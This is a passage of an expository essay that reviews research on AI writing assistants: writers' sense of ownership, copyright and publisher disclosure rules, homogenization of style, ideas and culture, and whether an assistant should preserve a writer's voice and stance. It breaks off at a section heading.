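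The feeling that a text is one's own, public credit for it, responsibility for what it says and copyright in it often belong to different people. Suppose a chief executive gives a speech that a staff speechwriter wrote. The executive presents it as their own and has to answer for its promises, but may feel no attachment to it. The speechwriter may feel that the speech is theirs but get no public credit. In the United States, the company would normally own the copyright, because an employee wrote the speech as part of their job.

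Writers can also still feel that a text is their own after an edit has changed its argument. The parent who signs the polished letter might feel that it is entirely theirs, since they chose the cause, wrote the draft and decided to send it. But the polished letter asks for less than they wanted. It also makes a firmer claim about the savings than their draft did, and a councillor could hold them to it.

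### What makes a text feel like one's own

The standard account of the feeling of ownership comes from workplace research. In *Toward a Theory of Psychological Ownership in Organizations* (2001), Jon Pierce, Tatiana Kostova and Kurt Dirks tried to explain why employees come to regard a project or an office they have no legal claim to as theirs. They proposed three routes to this feeling: controlling the thing, investing oneself in it, and coming to know it intimately.

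The parent has all three with the draft. They could change any word, they put time and family history into it, and they know why each phrase is there, including "as far as I can tell". On this theory, the kinds of help an assistant gives should affect the feeling differently:

| Kind of help | Control | Investment of self | Intimate knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | Kept | Kept | Kept |
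| Copyediting | Kept if the writer can review each change | Mostly kept | Mostly kept |
| Improving or rewriting | Reduced to accepting, rejecting or revising the assistant's wording | The work on the draft remains, but less of it shows | Reduced, because the writer has to learn a new text |
| Drafting from notes | Reduced to the notes and any later changes | Reduced to the notes | Mostly lost until the writer studies the draft |
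| Autocomplete | Kept over which words go in, but not over which ideas the assistant offers | Reduced with each accepted suggestion | Mostly kept, because the writer reads each suggestion |

Earlier experiments broadly support these predictions. According to the review in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (Joshi and Vogel, 2025), people felt less ownership when AI acted as the writer than when it acted as an editor. They also felt less when it suggested paragraphs instead of sentences, and when it inserted its suggestions automatically instead of letting the writer insert them.

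Whether the person or the assistant writes the first draft also seems to affect the feeling of ownership. *PeerPen* (2026) describes an assistant for people who offer mental health support online. Participants who wrote a reply first, then revised it with the assistant, called the process collaborative. Several who edited text supplied by the assistant felt more like proofreaders than authors.

Joshi and Vogel's own experiments concern investment. In their earlier *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (2024), people who wrote longer prompts for a short story felt more ownership of the story a model produced. Many had added plot details. The later study tried to encourage longer prompts by making short ones tedious to submit. Anyone who wrote fewer than 150 words had to hold down a button for up to a minute or move a slider up and down up to 225 times.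 In both conditions, the 29 participants wrote longer prompts and felt more ownership than with an ordinary button. However, they always used the ordinary button first, so practice may explain part of the difference.

In a second experiment, with 30 people, the program also suggested ways to expand the prompt. The prompts grew even longer, but the writers' sense of ownership didn't rise further. This suggests that the feeling comes from the writer's own thinking rather than from extra words alone.

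### Signing a postcard that AI wrote

Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) showed in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* that people will claim a text they don't feel is theirs. In July 2022 they asked 30 people to produce four postcards each from an imaginary trip to New York and publish them on a blog-style website. Each person wrote one postcard alone. For the other three, GPT-3 supplied a text in which they could change up to 30 words, a choice of three texts, or a single text they couldn't change.

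Participants then marked on a scale whether each postcard should belong to them or to the AI. They gave the AI much more ownership of all three kinds of AI postcard than of the one they had written. Being able to edit 30 words made people feel more in control, but it didn't reliably increase the ownership they claimed compared with receiving a finished text. Even so, for each kind of AI postcard, only six or seven of the 30 participants named the AI in the author field, and most gave only their own names.

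Some of their reasons resemble the usual defences of ghostwriting. One participant described AI as "really just a tool to say what the writer wants to say". Seventeen of the 30 thought disclosure shouldn't be compulsory, while others felt that hiding the AI's part was a bit like cheating.

A second study, with 96 people, compared AI with a human ghostwriter. Everyone received two postcards that GPT-3 had written, but the researchers attributed one to a person called Sasha. Participants credited the AI in 71 cases and the supposed human in 79. They also felt slightly more ownership when they thought AI had written the text (Cohen's *d* = 0.21), perhaps because they saw the AI as a tool and Sasha as someone with their own claim to the text.

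People credited the AI in 74% of cases in the second study, compared with 23% for the equivalent postcards in the first. This was probably mainly because the form was different. In the first study, people typed an author's name into an empty box, while in the second they chose from a list that included "AI". A byline is therefore weak evidence of who people feel owns a text, and the correlation between giving the AI ownership and giving it credit was only 0.24.

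The postcards described imaginary trips, and no one received them. In a letter to a friend, people might be more careful about credit, or less willing to admit that they had help.

### Whether matching the writer's style restores the feeling

If people disown AI text because it sounds like someone else, an assistant that imitates their style should reduce the problem. In the largest test of this among the studies here, *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026), 176 people wrote three professional texts of at least 200 words: an email without help, a proposal with AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", whom the program introduced as a style and tone coach. Half the participants first supplied a sample of their writing, and GPT-4o adapted its suggestions to a short description of their style.

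After each task, participants rated their personal ownership, responsibility, personal connection and emotional connection on a scale from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the four ratings into an ownership score. Compared with the email, this score was 1.03 points lower for the proposal (an effect size of roughly 0.7) and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. Participants also found the tasks easier with help, and their satisfaction mostly rose as ownership fell.

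The headline result for style matching is a gain of 0.43 points. But that figure averages all three tasks, including the email, for which nobody had any AI help. The researchers' more detailed model gives these estimates:

| | Email, no AI | Proposal, AI suggestions | Cover letter, "Emma" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without style matching | 5.58 | 4.43 | 4.35 |
| With style matching | 5.68 | 4.77 | 5.21 |

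For cover letters, style matching raised ownership by 0.86 points. It cut the gap between the letter and the unassisted email by about three-fifths, from 1.23 points to 0.47. For proposals, the gap shrank by only about a fifth, and the 0.34-point gain in ownership could be due to chance. A cover letter is about the person who writes it, so a sentence that doesn't sound like the writer may stand out more there than in a proposal for a software feature.

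The coaching persona had little effect without style matching. Participants read that Emma would help them refine their own draft, but the researchers prompted the model to continue the draft with one new sentence, much as they did for the proposal. The result therefore shows that calling an autocomplete tool a coach doesn't preserve ownership, but the study didn't test a coach that asked questions or commented on the writer's sentences.

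Two features of the design make the numbers less certain. Each kind of help came with a different kind of document, and nobody wrote a proposal or a cover letter alone, so some of the drop may reflect how people feel about those documents. Also, only the style-matching group supplied a writing sample, which may have made them feel more involved, whatever the assistant did with it.

Draxler and colleagues avoided this second problem. All 30 people in their first study supplied writing samples and believed that the AI had learnt their style, though this was true for only half. The adapted postcards did resemble the participants' own writing more closely, but ownership was no higher. Believing that the AI has matched one's style may matter more than whether it has. Or the study may have been too small, since a comparison with 15 people in each group would often miss a gain as large as the one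 Zhang and colleagues found. A statistical comparison favoured "no difference" by only 2.4 to 1.

Professional writers liked having an AI match their style, but this didn't lead them to use its suggestions more. In *It was 80% me, 20% AI*, Hwang, Liao and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 writers, whose work ranged from poetry to science writing. Each wrote two passages of about 200 words with suggestions from GPT-4, which had a sample of their work to imitate for only one of the passages. Most preferred the personalised version, and one compared it to a partner "that energizes you". But they asked both versions for suggestions about equally often and accepted a similar share.

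The researchers then showed work by six of these writers to 30 keen readers, who saw no difference in how well the two versions preserved the author's voice (3.30 against 3.37 out of 5). The study didn't measure ownership on a scale, so we can't tell how much of the feeling came back. Some writers thought they had contributed more with the ordinary version because they had to rewrite more. If so, a better match could spare writers the rewriting that makes a text feel like their own.

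Personalising the content of AI suggestions can backfire. In *AI Personalization Paradox*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 46 people read articles and then write an argumentative essay with AI suggestions. For about half, the suggestions drew only on passages they had highlighted; for the rest, they drew on the full articles. The first group highlighted more, partly to feed the AI. They then revised the AI's text less, leaving more of the writing to it, and felt less ownership and autonomy.

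Style matching probably restores some of the feeling of ownership in personal documents, but the three-fifths estimate rests on one study and one kind of letter. It can also produce unsuitable prose. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, one participant supplied a story about gardening as their writing sample, and their cover letter to a software company then described a tool as "akin to breaths of fresh air revitalizing weary landscapes".

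### Who owns the copyright in an edited text

Copyright depends on who created the wording, regardless of who feels it is theirs. The US Copyright Office's January 2025 report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2: Copyrightability*, confirmed that copyright protects only human expression. Authors don't lose protection by using AI as an aid, but the Office concluded that prompts alone didn't give users of the systems then available enough control over the output to be its authors.

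The part of the report most relevant to edited text concerns people who give an AI system their own work to alter. The Office gives the example of an artist who put a drawing through an image generator. The Office registered the resulting picture, but the protection covered only the artist's own expression that was still perceptible in it. People can also claim copyright in their creative changes to AI output, or in how they select and arrange it.

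This approach gives different results for the two edits to the library letter. The parent wrote the draft and owns its copyright, and correcting "their" doesn't change that. The polished letter contains few of the parent's phrases. Copyright doesn't cover facts or ideas, such as a small saving or a loss of goodwill, so the parent might be able to claim only the surviving wording and perhaps the order of the points. Telling the assistant to make the letter more formal wouldn't make the parent the author of the sentences it wrote, though they would still own the copyright in the draft.

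A federal appeals court also required a human author in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025. But the applicant had named a machine as the sole author of a picture, so the court didn't have to decide how much AI editing a human text can undergo and still qualify for copyright. British law would be more relevant to a letter about Mill Road. In 1988 it gave copyright in computer-generated works without a human author to whoever made the necessary arrangements, although the government consulted in late 2024 on removing that rule.

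These questions matter much more to a novelist selling a manuscript than to a parent writing to a council. Copyright also can't be used to judge whether an edit respected the writer's position. Deleting "don't" from the draft's first sentence would reverse its stance, but the parent would still own all of the copyright.

### What publishers ask writers to disclose

Publishers' rules are mainly about authorship claims and responsibility. Draxler and colleagues describe the criteria of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which require an author to contribute substantially to the work, draft or critically revise it, approve the final version and take responsibility for it. An AI system can't take responsibility for the work. By 2023, *Nature* and the preprint server arXiv had adopted policies against listing text generators as authors, and recommended mentioning their use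 in the methods section instead.

Some publishers treat language editing more leniently than generation. In 2025 Springer Nature didn't require authors to declare what it called AI-assisted copy editing, meaning improvements to the readability, style, grammar or tone of human-written text. The exemption didn't cover "generative editorial work". Authors remained accountable for the final version and had to agree that the edits reflected their original work.

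Amazon's rules for self-published books made a similar distinction that year. Authors had to tell the company about text that AI had created, even if they had edited it substantially. They didn't have to report using AI to refine or check text they had written themselves. Two books with the same mix of human and AI wording could therefore face different rules, depending on whether the person or the model wrote first. Publishers revise these policies often, so authors need to check the current version when they submit.

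The polished library letter shows how much an exemption for editing can allow. Amazon's definition would treat it as the parent's own text with AI assistance. Springer Nature's would exempt the change of tone, but the new concession about budgets might or might not count as generative work. Readers can learn something from these rules about where the words came from, but not that an edit has weakened the writer's argument.

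### Does a feeling of ownership show that an edit was acceptable?

Springer Nature's requirement that authors agree to the edits reflects the common and reasonable view that no one is better placed than the writer to judge whether a text still says what they meant. Many of the professionals whom Hwang and colleagues interviewed held a version of this view. They believed that a text was authentically theirs if they had done the "content gatekeeping" by deciding what went in, even if they had not written the words. By that standard, the polished letter is authentically the parent's if the parent reads it and feels that it is theirs.

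But gatekeeping works only if the writer notices what has changed, and many writers in the studies by Röttger and colleagues and by Baumler and colleagues apparently didn't. Writers also can't use it to catch a suggestion that has changed their own opinion.

People's memory of what they wrote is also unreliable. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) reports that people were worst at recalling who contributed what when they had mixed their own work with AI's, and that they were more confident than accurate. A parent who remembers writing "minimal" may sincerely defend a claim the assistant introduced.

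Feeling at ease with an assistant doesn't guarantee careful checking either. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to write cover letters with an assistant whose suggestions sometimes contained deliberate spelling and grammar mistakes. All of them noticed that there were mistakes, but those who had watched a video explaining how the system worked found it easier to use and produced letters with more errors than those who had learnt only how to operate it. People who let spelling mistakes through could easily also miss an edit that softens a demand.

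More basically, feeling that a text is one's own doesn't prove that it is faithful. Control, effort and familiar phrasing all increase the feeling, but none of them ensures faithfulness. Suppose the library letter is edited in two ways. One version says, "My kids learnt to read at Mill Road, and I don't think the council should rush this." The other says, "I oppose the closure of the Mill Road library, where my children learnt to read. The saving is probably small." The parent may well feel more ownership of the first because it sounds like them, but only the second keeps their position.

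Exaggeration in an AI's suggestions could be harder to spot when they match the writer's style. Zhang and colleagues noticed that some suggestions that weren't matched sounded more confident than the surrounding draft supported, which made them seem foreign. In the same study, people took about five percentage points more of their text from the AI when it matched their style.

Not feeling that a text is one's own is better evidence, because a writer who says "that isn't me" has usually noticed something, but it doesn't prove that the edit was wrong. A second-language writer may feel distant from a corrected letter and still be glad to send it, and most of the people with AI postcards put their names to texts they didn't regard as theirs.

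Responsibility is a more useful check for the parent because it concerns what the letter says. They can apply the test for hedges to the whole letter by asking whether they would defend each claim and request at a council meeting.

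## Whether many writers' texts become more alike

Suppose a hundred parents use the same assistant to write to the council about the library, and each would defend every word of their letter at a meeting. The official who opens the letters might still notice that they sound alike. No parent could have noticed this, because it isn't a fault in any one letter.

Homogenization is a fall in the differences between texts by different writers, so it can only happen to a collection. In this invented example, an assistant makes four letters clearer, as readers rate them out of 10, and moves each letter's average sentence length halfway towards 17 words:

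| Letter | Clarity of draft | Clarity after editing | Words per sentence in draft | Words per sentence after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 7 | 9 | 13 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 7 | 8 | 21 | 19 |
| D | 5 | 7 | 25 | 21 |

Every letter has improved, and the mean across the four is still 17 words per sentence. But the variance, the average squared distance from that mean, has fallen from 40 to 10.

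If the assistant had instead added five words to every sentence, all four letters would have changed and the variance would still be 40. For the same reason, van Nuenen's finding that rewritten stories had fewer contractions on average doesn't by itself show that the stories became more alike.

Variance covers one feature at a time. To compare whole texts, researchers often average the similarity between pairs. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, define the homogenization of an essay *d* on a topic *t* as

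hom(*d* | *t*) = (1 / (*n* − 1)) × Σ sim(*d*, *d*′)

where *n* is the number of essays on the topic, and the sum adds up the similarity of *d* to each of the others. The average of these scores describes the collection.

Texts can become more alike in style, ideas or cultural references, and *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites evidence of all three. The library letters would become more alike in style if they all opened with "While the council faces", in ideas if they all complained about the length of the consultation, and in cultural references if one parent's Eid story hour and another's shelf of Welsh picture books both became "community activities".

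### Style, in an experiment and in published writing

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 880,000 texts from seven datasets. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the final version in August 2026. To measure style, the researchers gave each text a writing complexity score, the average of four measures of vocabulary and one of sentence structure. They then measured how much the scores varied between texts.

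In a controlled experiment, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrote 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers, all from before ChatGPT. The variance reportedly fell by 21% to 50%, which means the typical distance from the average fell by about 11% to 29%.

The detailed results for two of the prompts vary more than this range suggests. Variance fell in 11 of 12 combinations of model, prompt and type of text, though by less than 20% in two of them. It rose by 23% in the other, Llama 3's grammar edits of the abstracts. Even the grammar prompt was a request to "rewrite" the text and make any other necessary revisions, so the experiment didn't test proofreading.

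The researchers also tracked how much complexity varied from month to month in about 318,000 stories from a Reddit forum, 380,000 articles from the local news site Patch and 80,000 arXiv abstracts, all published since January 2018. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the variance trended downwards in all three. On arXiv it had already been falling, and the decline became steeper.

Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), a press summary, also mentions a sharp drop when ChatGPT appeared. But the statistics show a sudden drop only for Patch, and it's hard to see how a new tool could have changed a whole site's writing so quickly. The share of texts that a detector classed as AI-written helped to predict later changes in variance for arXiv and Reddit, but not for Patch. However, the Reddit analysis used 20 months of past values for each prediction, which is a lot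 to fit to 83 months of data.

The experiment is good evidence that rewriting can make texts more alike, because it compared the same texts before and after rewriting. But one model rewrote every text under one instruction, whereas real writers use different tools and reject some changes. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), which tested whether rewriting hides a researcher's native language, treats such results as an upper limit on what happens in practice.

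The monthly figures describe what people published but can't show why it changed. The detector also works best on texts that are almost entirely AI-written, so it probably missed many drafts that people wrote themselves and then had a model polish.

### What rewritten texts still reveal about their authors

Sourati and colleagues then tested whether rewriting makes it harder to infer an author's traits. They used Facebook posts, student essays, speeches by members of the US Congress and reactions to news articles, all by people whose traits they knew from public records or questionnaires. They trained classifiers to predict those traits from the original texts, then applied the classifiers to rewritten versions.

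The classifiers' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and equal 1 for perfect predictions, fell for all six kinds of trait. For gender, the score fell from 0.69 to 0.62, where guessing would give 0.50. For age group, it fell from 0.35 to 0.26, barely better than the 0.24 for guessing. The classifiers also more often mistook writers of rewritten texts for older people, men or Democrats.

This doesn't prove that the differences between authors disappeared. If rewriting made every speaker sound ten years older, a classifier trained on the originals would make many more mistakes, even though the younger speakers still sounded younger than the rest. Researchers could distinguish a shift shared by all authors from a loss of differences between them by training a second classifier on rewritten texts.

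Some links between word choice and traits weakened substantially. The gap between men and women in their use of negative emotion words shrank from a Cohen's *d* of 0.25 to 0.09. But other links that the researchers count as lost hardly changed. The correlation between extraversion and pronoun use, for example, fell from 0.064 to 0.055, just enough to make it statistically insignificant.

Sourati and colleagues worry that doctors and psychologists could miss signs of illness in edited text. They also acknowledge that text that reveals less about its writer would help protect them from surveillance and discrimination. A job applicant, for example, may be glad that their cover letter no longer gives away their age.

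### Diwali, biryani and a request for leave

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested whether AI suggestions make writing from two countries more alike. They asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and to write an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Just over half received autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o, which had no instruction to favour either culture.

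The average similarity between Indian and American texts, measured with embeddings, was 0.48 without AI suggestions and 0.54 with them (*d* = 0.44). Texts from the same country also became more alike, so part of this convergence was not specific to comparisons between the two countries.

The researchers compared assisted writers in each country with unaided writers in the other to see which group's writing moved towards the other's. Suggestions moved Indian writing towards unaided American writing (*d* = 0.22) more than they moved American writing towards unaided Indian writing (*d* = 0.12). This fits a pull towards American style, but the difference between the two effects is small. The researchers also treated thousands of pairs of texts as independent even though the same few dozen people wrote them, so the results look more certain than they are.

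The suggestions themselves are clearer evidence of a Western default. The first food the model suggested to Indian participants was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Most people did not accept these suggestions, but three of the 36 Indian participants who received suggestions named sushi as their favourite food, compared with none of the 24 who did not.

The changes were subtler when people stuck to their own subject. One unaided essay on Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family and honouring cows. An assisted one still mentioned lamps and fireworks but added gifts, family gatherings and "happiness and warmth", which would suit many holidays. Polishing the library letter removed the parent's own details in the same way.

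Grammatical errors fell by a similar amount in both groups, so the model was not simply correcting the English of second-language writers. The convergence also extended beyond food and festivals to emails to a boss. A classifier could tell whether an Indian or an American had written the email 83% of the time without suggestions, but only 60% of the time with them. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for about 55% of the assisted emails.

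Agarwal and colleagues studied suggestions that appeared while people were writing, and Indian participants took about half of their text from these suggestions. An assistant that corrected a finished essay about Laxmi would have to delete what the writer had said about her to have the same effect.

### Ideas, from two early experiments to the 2026 meta-analysis

Padmakumar and He had 38 experienced writers produce 300 short argumentative essays, some alone and some with suggestions from one of two models. The average similarity between the essays' main points was 0.154 for people writing alone, 0.158 with the basic version of GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT, a version trained on human feedback. Only InstructGPT made a statistically reliable difference, although both models supplied about a third of the text. The sentences people wrote themselves were as varied when they used a model as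 when they wrote alone.

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people, some of whom could request ideas from GPT-4, to write eight-sentence adventure stories. Readers rated the stories of people who could request up to five ideas as 8% more novel and 9% more useful, meaning more suitable for the audience and more publishable. But the stories by people with access to AI ideas were also more similar to one another. The difference was less than one point on a 100-point scale, or roughly a tenth of the range of the unaided stories, which spanned only about eight points.

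*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 effect sizes from 19 such studies. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of *d* = 0.334. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI-assisted work would have a higher similarity score than a randomly chosen unaided work about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference.

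The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as suggesting ways to improve public transport (Dolan, 2026, *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*), and weaker in open-ended exercises such as listing uses for a paperclip. A letter asking a council to keep a library open is probably closer to the transport problem, because the number of arguments it can make is limited. A few studies found that people's ideas stayed more alike after they stopped using AI, but De Rooij and Biskjaer regard that evidence as preliminary.

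An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), reported a much larger effect. When people worked with AI, the diversity of their ideas fell by 0.86 (Hedges' *g*), while creativity rose by 0.27. The two reviews agree on the direction of the effect but not on whether it is small or large, so 0.334 is best treated as provisional. Most of this research concerns people who ask AI for ideas, and it may not apply to someone who wants a finished text corrected.

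### Forty-four years of conference papers

If AI editing makes writing more uniform, the effect should be visible in a field whose authors use it heavily. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues looked for it in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), which analyzed 14,262 papers from every meeting of CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction, between 1982 and 2026. They concluded that the prose had not become more uniform. Between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026, one measure of vocabulary variety rose by 19%, and sentence lengths varied as much as before.

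But these results measure variety within each paper, while homogenization is a loss of differences between papers. If every author adopted the same wide vocabulary, each paper would score as more varied while the papers grew more alike. The rise in variety could even result from AI editing, because the models in van Nuenen's experiment also increased lexical diversity. The CHI figures therefore contradict those of Sourati and colleagues less than Kosch and colleagues suggest.

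They tested convergence directly only once, by counting the four-word phrases that occurred in at least two of 25 papers from the same year. From 2009 to 2020, these made up 0.37% to 0.41% of all four-word phrases. The share rose to 0.42% to 0.45% in 2021–2025, then fell back to 0.39% in 2026.

The timing of the increase does not fit AI use well. It began with papers submitted in September 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and disappeared in the year when AI use was probably most common. However, the test counts a phrase shared by two papers the same as one shared by all 25, so it could miss a few phrases that had spread to every paper. The conference also grew quickly, dropped its page limits and turned towards research on AI during these years, and any of these changes could have affected the writing.

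Shared habits of word choice can fade quickly. "Delve" became about nine times as common in CHI papers between 2022 and 2024, then returned to its 2022 level by 2026. This fits Nakajima and Mizuno's finding that each generation of models leaves a different trace. Papers from one year could therefore closely resemble one another but not papers from two years later.

### How much convergence matters

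One reason to worry less is that the effects are mostly small, and another is that weaker writers benefit most. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, when people who had scored low on a creativity test could use up to five AI-generated ideas, readers rated their stories as much as 27% better written. That brought them level with the most creative writers, who gained almost nothing. Texts become more alike in quality when weaker writers catch up, and few people would object to that.

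Much writing was also uniform long before AI. The share of repeated phrases in CHI papers was 0.61% in 1982, higher than in any year since ChatGPT appeared. Cover letters, condolences and scientific abstracts have always followed patterns, partly because patterns help readers. A doctor with fifty referral letters to read may prefer them to have the same layout.

Convergence might also be avoidable. The basic GPT-3 model didn't reliably make essays more alike, so language models don't necessarily have this effect. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that several assistants with different roles could expose writers to a wider range of ideas than one general assistant, at the risk of distracting them. In their experiment, Sourati and colleagues used a single prompt for each comparison. If some people asked for plain language and others for formal prose, their texts might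 differ more than those results imply.

Switching between today's chatbots may not make writers' texts much more varied. Dolan describes a study in which Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people. Answers from different chatbots were much more alike than answers from different people. When the researchers adjusted the settings to make the chatbots' answers more random, the chatbots produced nonsense.

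Variety among assistants could also hide the loss of voice. Suppose letters A and C in the example go to an assistant that moves sentence length halfway towards 10 words, and B and D go to one that moves it halfway towards 24. The edited letters, from A to D, average 9.5, 18.5, 15.5 and 24.5 words per sentence. Their variance is about 29, much closer to the original 40. But C originally had longer sentences than B and now has shorter ones. The collection has recovered most of its variety, but much of it now reflects which assistant people used.

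### Why no single writer would prevent it

A writer whose AI-assisted stories get better ratings has a reason to keep using AI, even as stories in general become less novel. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each person's sensible choice leaves the group worse off.

The library letters could work the same way. Suppose polishing a letter makes it 2 points more persuasive, but each polished letter also makes every letter in the pile 0.05 points less persuasive, because the official begins to suspect an organised campaign. A parent who polishes alone gains 1.95 points. If all hundred parents polish their letters, each gains 2 points and loses 5, ending up 3 points worse off than if nobody had. Yet a parent who then went back to their own draft would lose 2 points and regain only 0.05.

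These numbers are invented, and the outcome depends on them. If each polished letter took only 0.01 points from the others, everyone would still end up 1 point ahead, and there would be no dilemma. No experiment described here measured how much less persuasive a text becomes when readers have seen many like it. Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike* reports a broader warning, from an opinion paper by University of Southern California researchers, that homogenization could reduce humanity's collective wisdom and ability to adapt. That harm would be very hard to measure.

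People who want to sound like themselves do have a personal reason to resist convergence, and they preserve some variety as a side effect. But this reason may be weak, since the participants in the study by Baumler and colleagues were content with letters that still sounded more like the model than like them. Wanting to sound like oneself also doesn't protect variety of ideas, because a parent cannot know that ninety-nine others are making the same point. The company that makes the assistant could measure convergence across all its users, but each user will judge the assistant by what it does for their own letter.

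## Whether voice and stance should be constraints or things to improve

An assistant editing a parent's letter can treat the parent's voice and position as things to improve or as constraints. If it tries to improve them, they count towards the letter's quality along with clarity and correctness, and a large gain in one can make up for a loss in another. If it treats them as constraints, it rules out any version that changes them and chooses the best of what remains.

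Whether voice and stance are constraints or part of a total score can decide which letter the parent gets. Suppose the corrected letter scores 6 out of 10 for polish and 10 for faithfulness to the parent's voice and position, while the polished letter scores 9 and 4. If polish counts for 70% of the total and faithfulness for 30%, the polished letter wins by 7.5 to 7.2. If faithfulness must be at least 9, the polished letter is ruled out. Giving faithfulness more weight would reverse the first result, but in other letters a big enough gain in polish could still outweigh a change of meaning.

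### The argument for constraints

The case for treating voice and stance as constraints has four premises:

1. Readers attribute the beliefs, confidence and character they find in a text to its author.
2. The author has to answer for them.
3. Authors often fail to notice or undo changes they didn't ask for.
4. Permission to change one feature of a text isn't permission to change the others.

Unless the author asks for something else, an assistant should leave their voice, hedges and position unchanged, and point out any problems it finds in them.

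The experiments on readers' impressions and on how little writers edit support the claims about attribution and about what authors miss. The claim about permission is moral and rests on how people treat other work they do for one another. A decorator hired to paint the hall shouldn't repaint the kitchen, even if the client might like the result. None of these claims depends on the writer having a good voice or the right position. The letter about the library would still belong to the parent if it were badly written and its position were wrong.

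### Writers who might gain from a new voice

If readers judge people by their prose, that could be a reason to change the prose. In a study by Röttger and colleagues, readers were far more likely to think AI-assisted writers were educated native speakers. A council might take a parent who learnt English at thirty more seriously if an assistant polished their letter, so preserving the parent's voice could leave them at a disadvantage.

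The effect is also largest for the people who come across worst. Röttger and colleagues estimated that AI assistance made writers seem 18.3 points more confident if their own paragraph was at the 10th percentile, but only 2.6 points more if it was at the 90th. Some of that gap may be chance, because a paragraph that happened to draw unimpressed readers would score low, and almost any second paragraph would score higher. But weaker writers probably do have more to gain.

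One reply is that fluent prose is an advantage only if other people lack it. If every letter to the council reads like a graduate's, councillors will stop treating fluency as a sign of anything. Röttger and colleagues suggest that employers may already distrust written applications for this reason, and that unequal access to AI could widen existing gaps. That may be true, but it's a poor reason to refuse help to an individual second-language writer, because native speakers have always had this advantage and nobody asks them to give it up.

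A better reply is that the decision belongs to the writer. In the same study, people generally disliked the idea of AI changing the background that readers would infer from their writing. But that result is an average across British adults, so it is weak evidence about the minority with most to gain from such a change. Some of them would want to sound like a native speaker and others would hate it, and an assistant can't tell which from the draft alone.

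This objection limits the default but doesn't overturn it. Preserving someone's voice shouldn't mean preserving a learner's errors, and an assistant should make it easy to get a change of register. It shouldn't wait to be asked, because the people who would benefit most may not realise that their register puts them at a disadvantage. Adding one sentence after the corrected letter, to offer a more formal version and explain why the parent might want it, would solve most of the problem. If the parent accepts, the constraint on voice no longer applies.

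### Readers' interest in accuracy

A text can affect people other than its author. If the parent's letter understates the saving from closing the library, councillors may make a worse decision and other residents may be worse off as a result. An assistant that improves the wording of a false sentence also makes it more persuasive. On this view, a writer's position deserves protection only to the extent that it is true.

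Most of this is compatible with treating voice and stance as constraints, which rules out silent changes but not criticism. If the assistant has reason to think the saving is large, it should tell the parent instead of quietly correcting the letter. The assistant may be wrong, and the parent may have a newer budget. A quiet correction also leaves the parent believing the old figure, so they may repeat it at the council meeting and contradict their own letter.

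Readers' interest in accuracy also supports preserving hedges, since deleting an accurate "probably" misinforms them. That interest applies much more clearly to facts than to opinions, and the parent is entitled to a mistaken opinion about whether the council should close the library.

The objection does outweigh the writer's wishes when the writer knows a claim is false and the claim could seriously harm someone. If the author of a health leaflet insists on a dangerous dose after a warning, the assistant should refuse to work on that passage and explain why. Even then, it shouldn't correct the dose without telling the author, because an author who doesn't know about the change might well put the old number back.

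### What a writer's approval proves

Most of the writers in the political-opinion experiments preferred the AI's paragraph to their own. Saved effort can't explain this, because they had already written their own. Perhaps they noticed the changes and liked them. Warnings didn't change writers' choices, which seems to support that reading.

However, a general warning doesn't show writers which sentence to worry about, so they could believe it and still not notice that "minimal" is a stronger claim than "probably small". The result shows that ignorance of the general risk doesn't explain the preference, but writers may still have missed the particular change.

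They also had to choose between whole paragraphs. A writer who wanted the AI's clarity without its more extreme position had to separate the two themselves. In a follow-up study, Röttger and colleagues tried to do this for writers by generating several AI paragraphs and selecting the one that a program predicted would exaggerate the writer's position least. This cut the exaggeration by about half, but writers preferred the AI's paragraph in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. The selected paragraphs made writers seem clearer and more confident than their own writing did, but less so than ordinary AI paragraphs.

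That is a real drawback, and the researchers point out that it gives developers little incentive to build assistants that distort less. But the model in that test was writing from bullet points. When a writer supplies a finished letter, the assistant can fix errors and untangle sentences without guessing how strongly to argue, so clarity and faithfulness may be easier to combine.

If a writer has seen a change and approved it, the change should stand. Suppose a parent is writing a letter, and the assistant shows them "probably small" and "minimal" side by side. If they pick "minimal", nobody else has grounds to object on their behalf. Approval of a whole rewritten letter is much weaker evidence that the parent wanted the change, because they may have liked the new claim, missed it, or accepted it for the sake of the other edits.

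### What a request leaves unsaid

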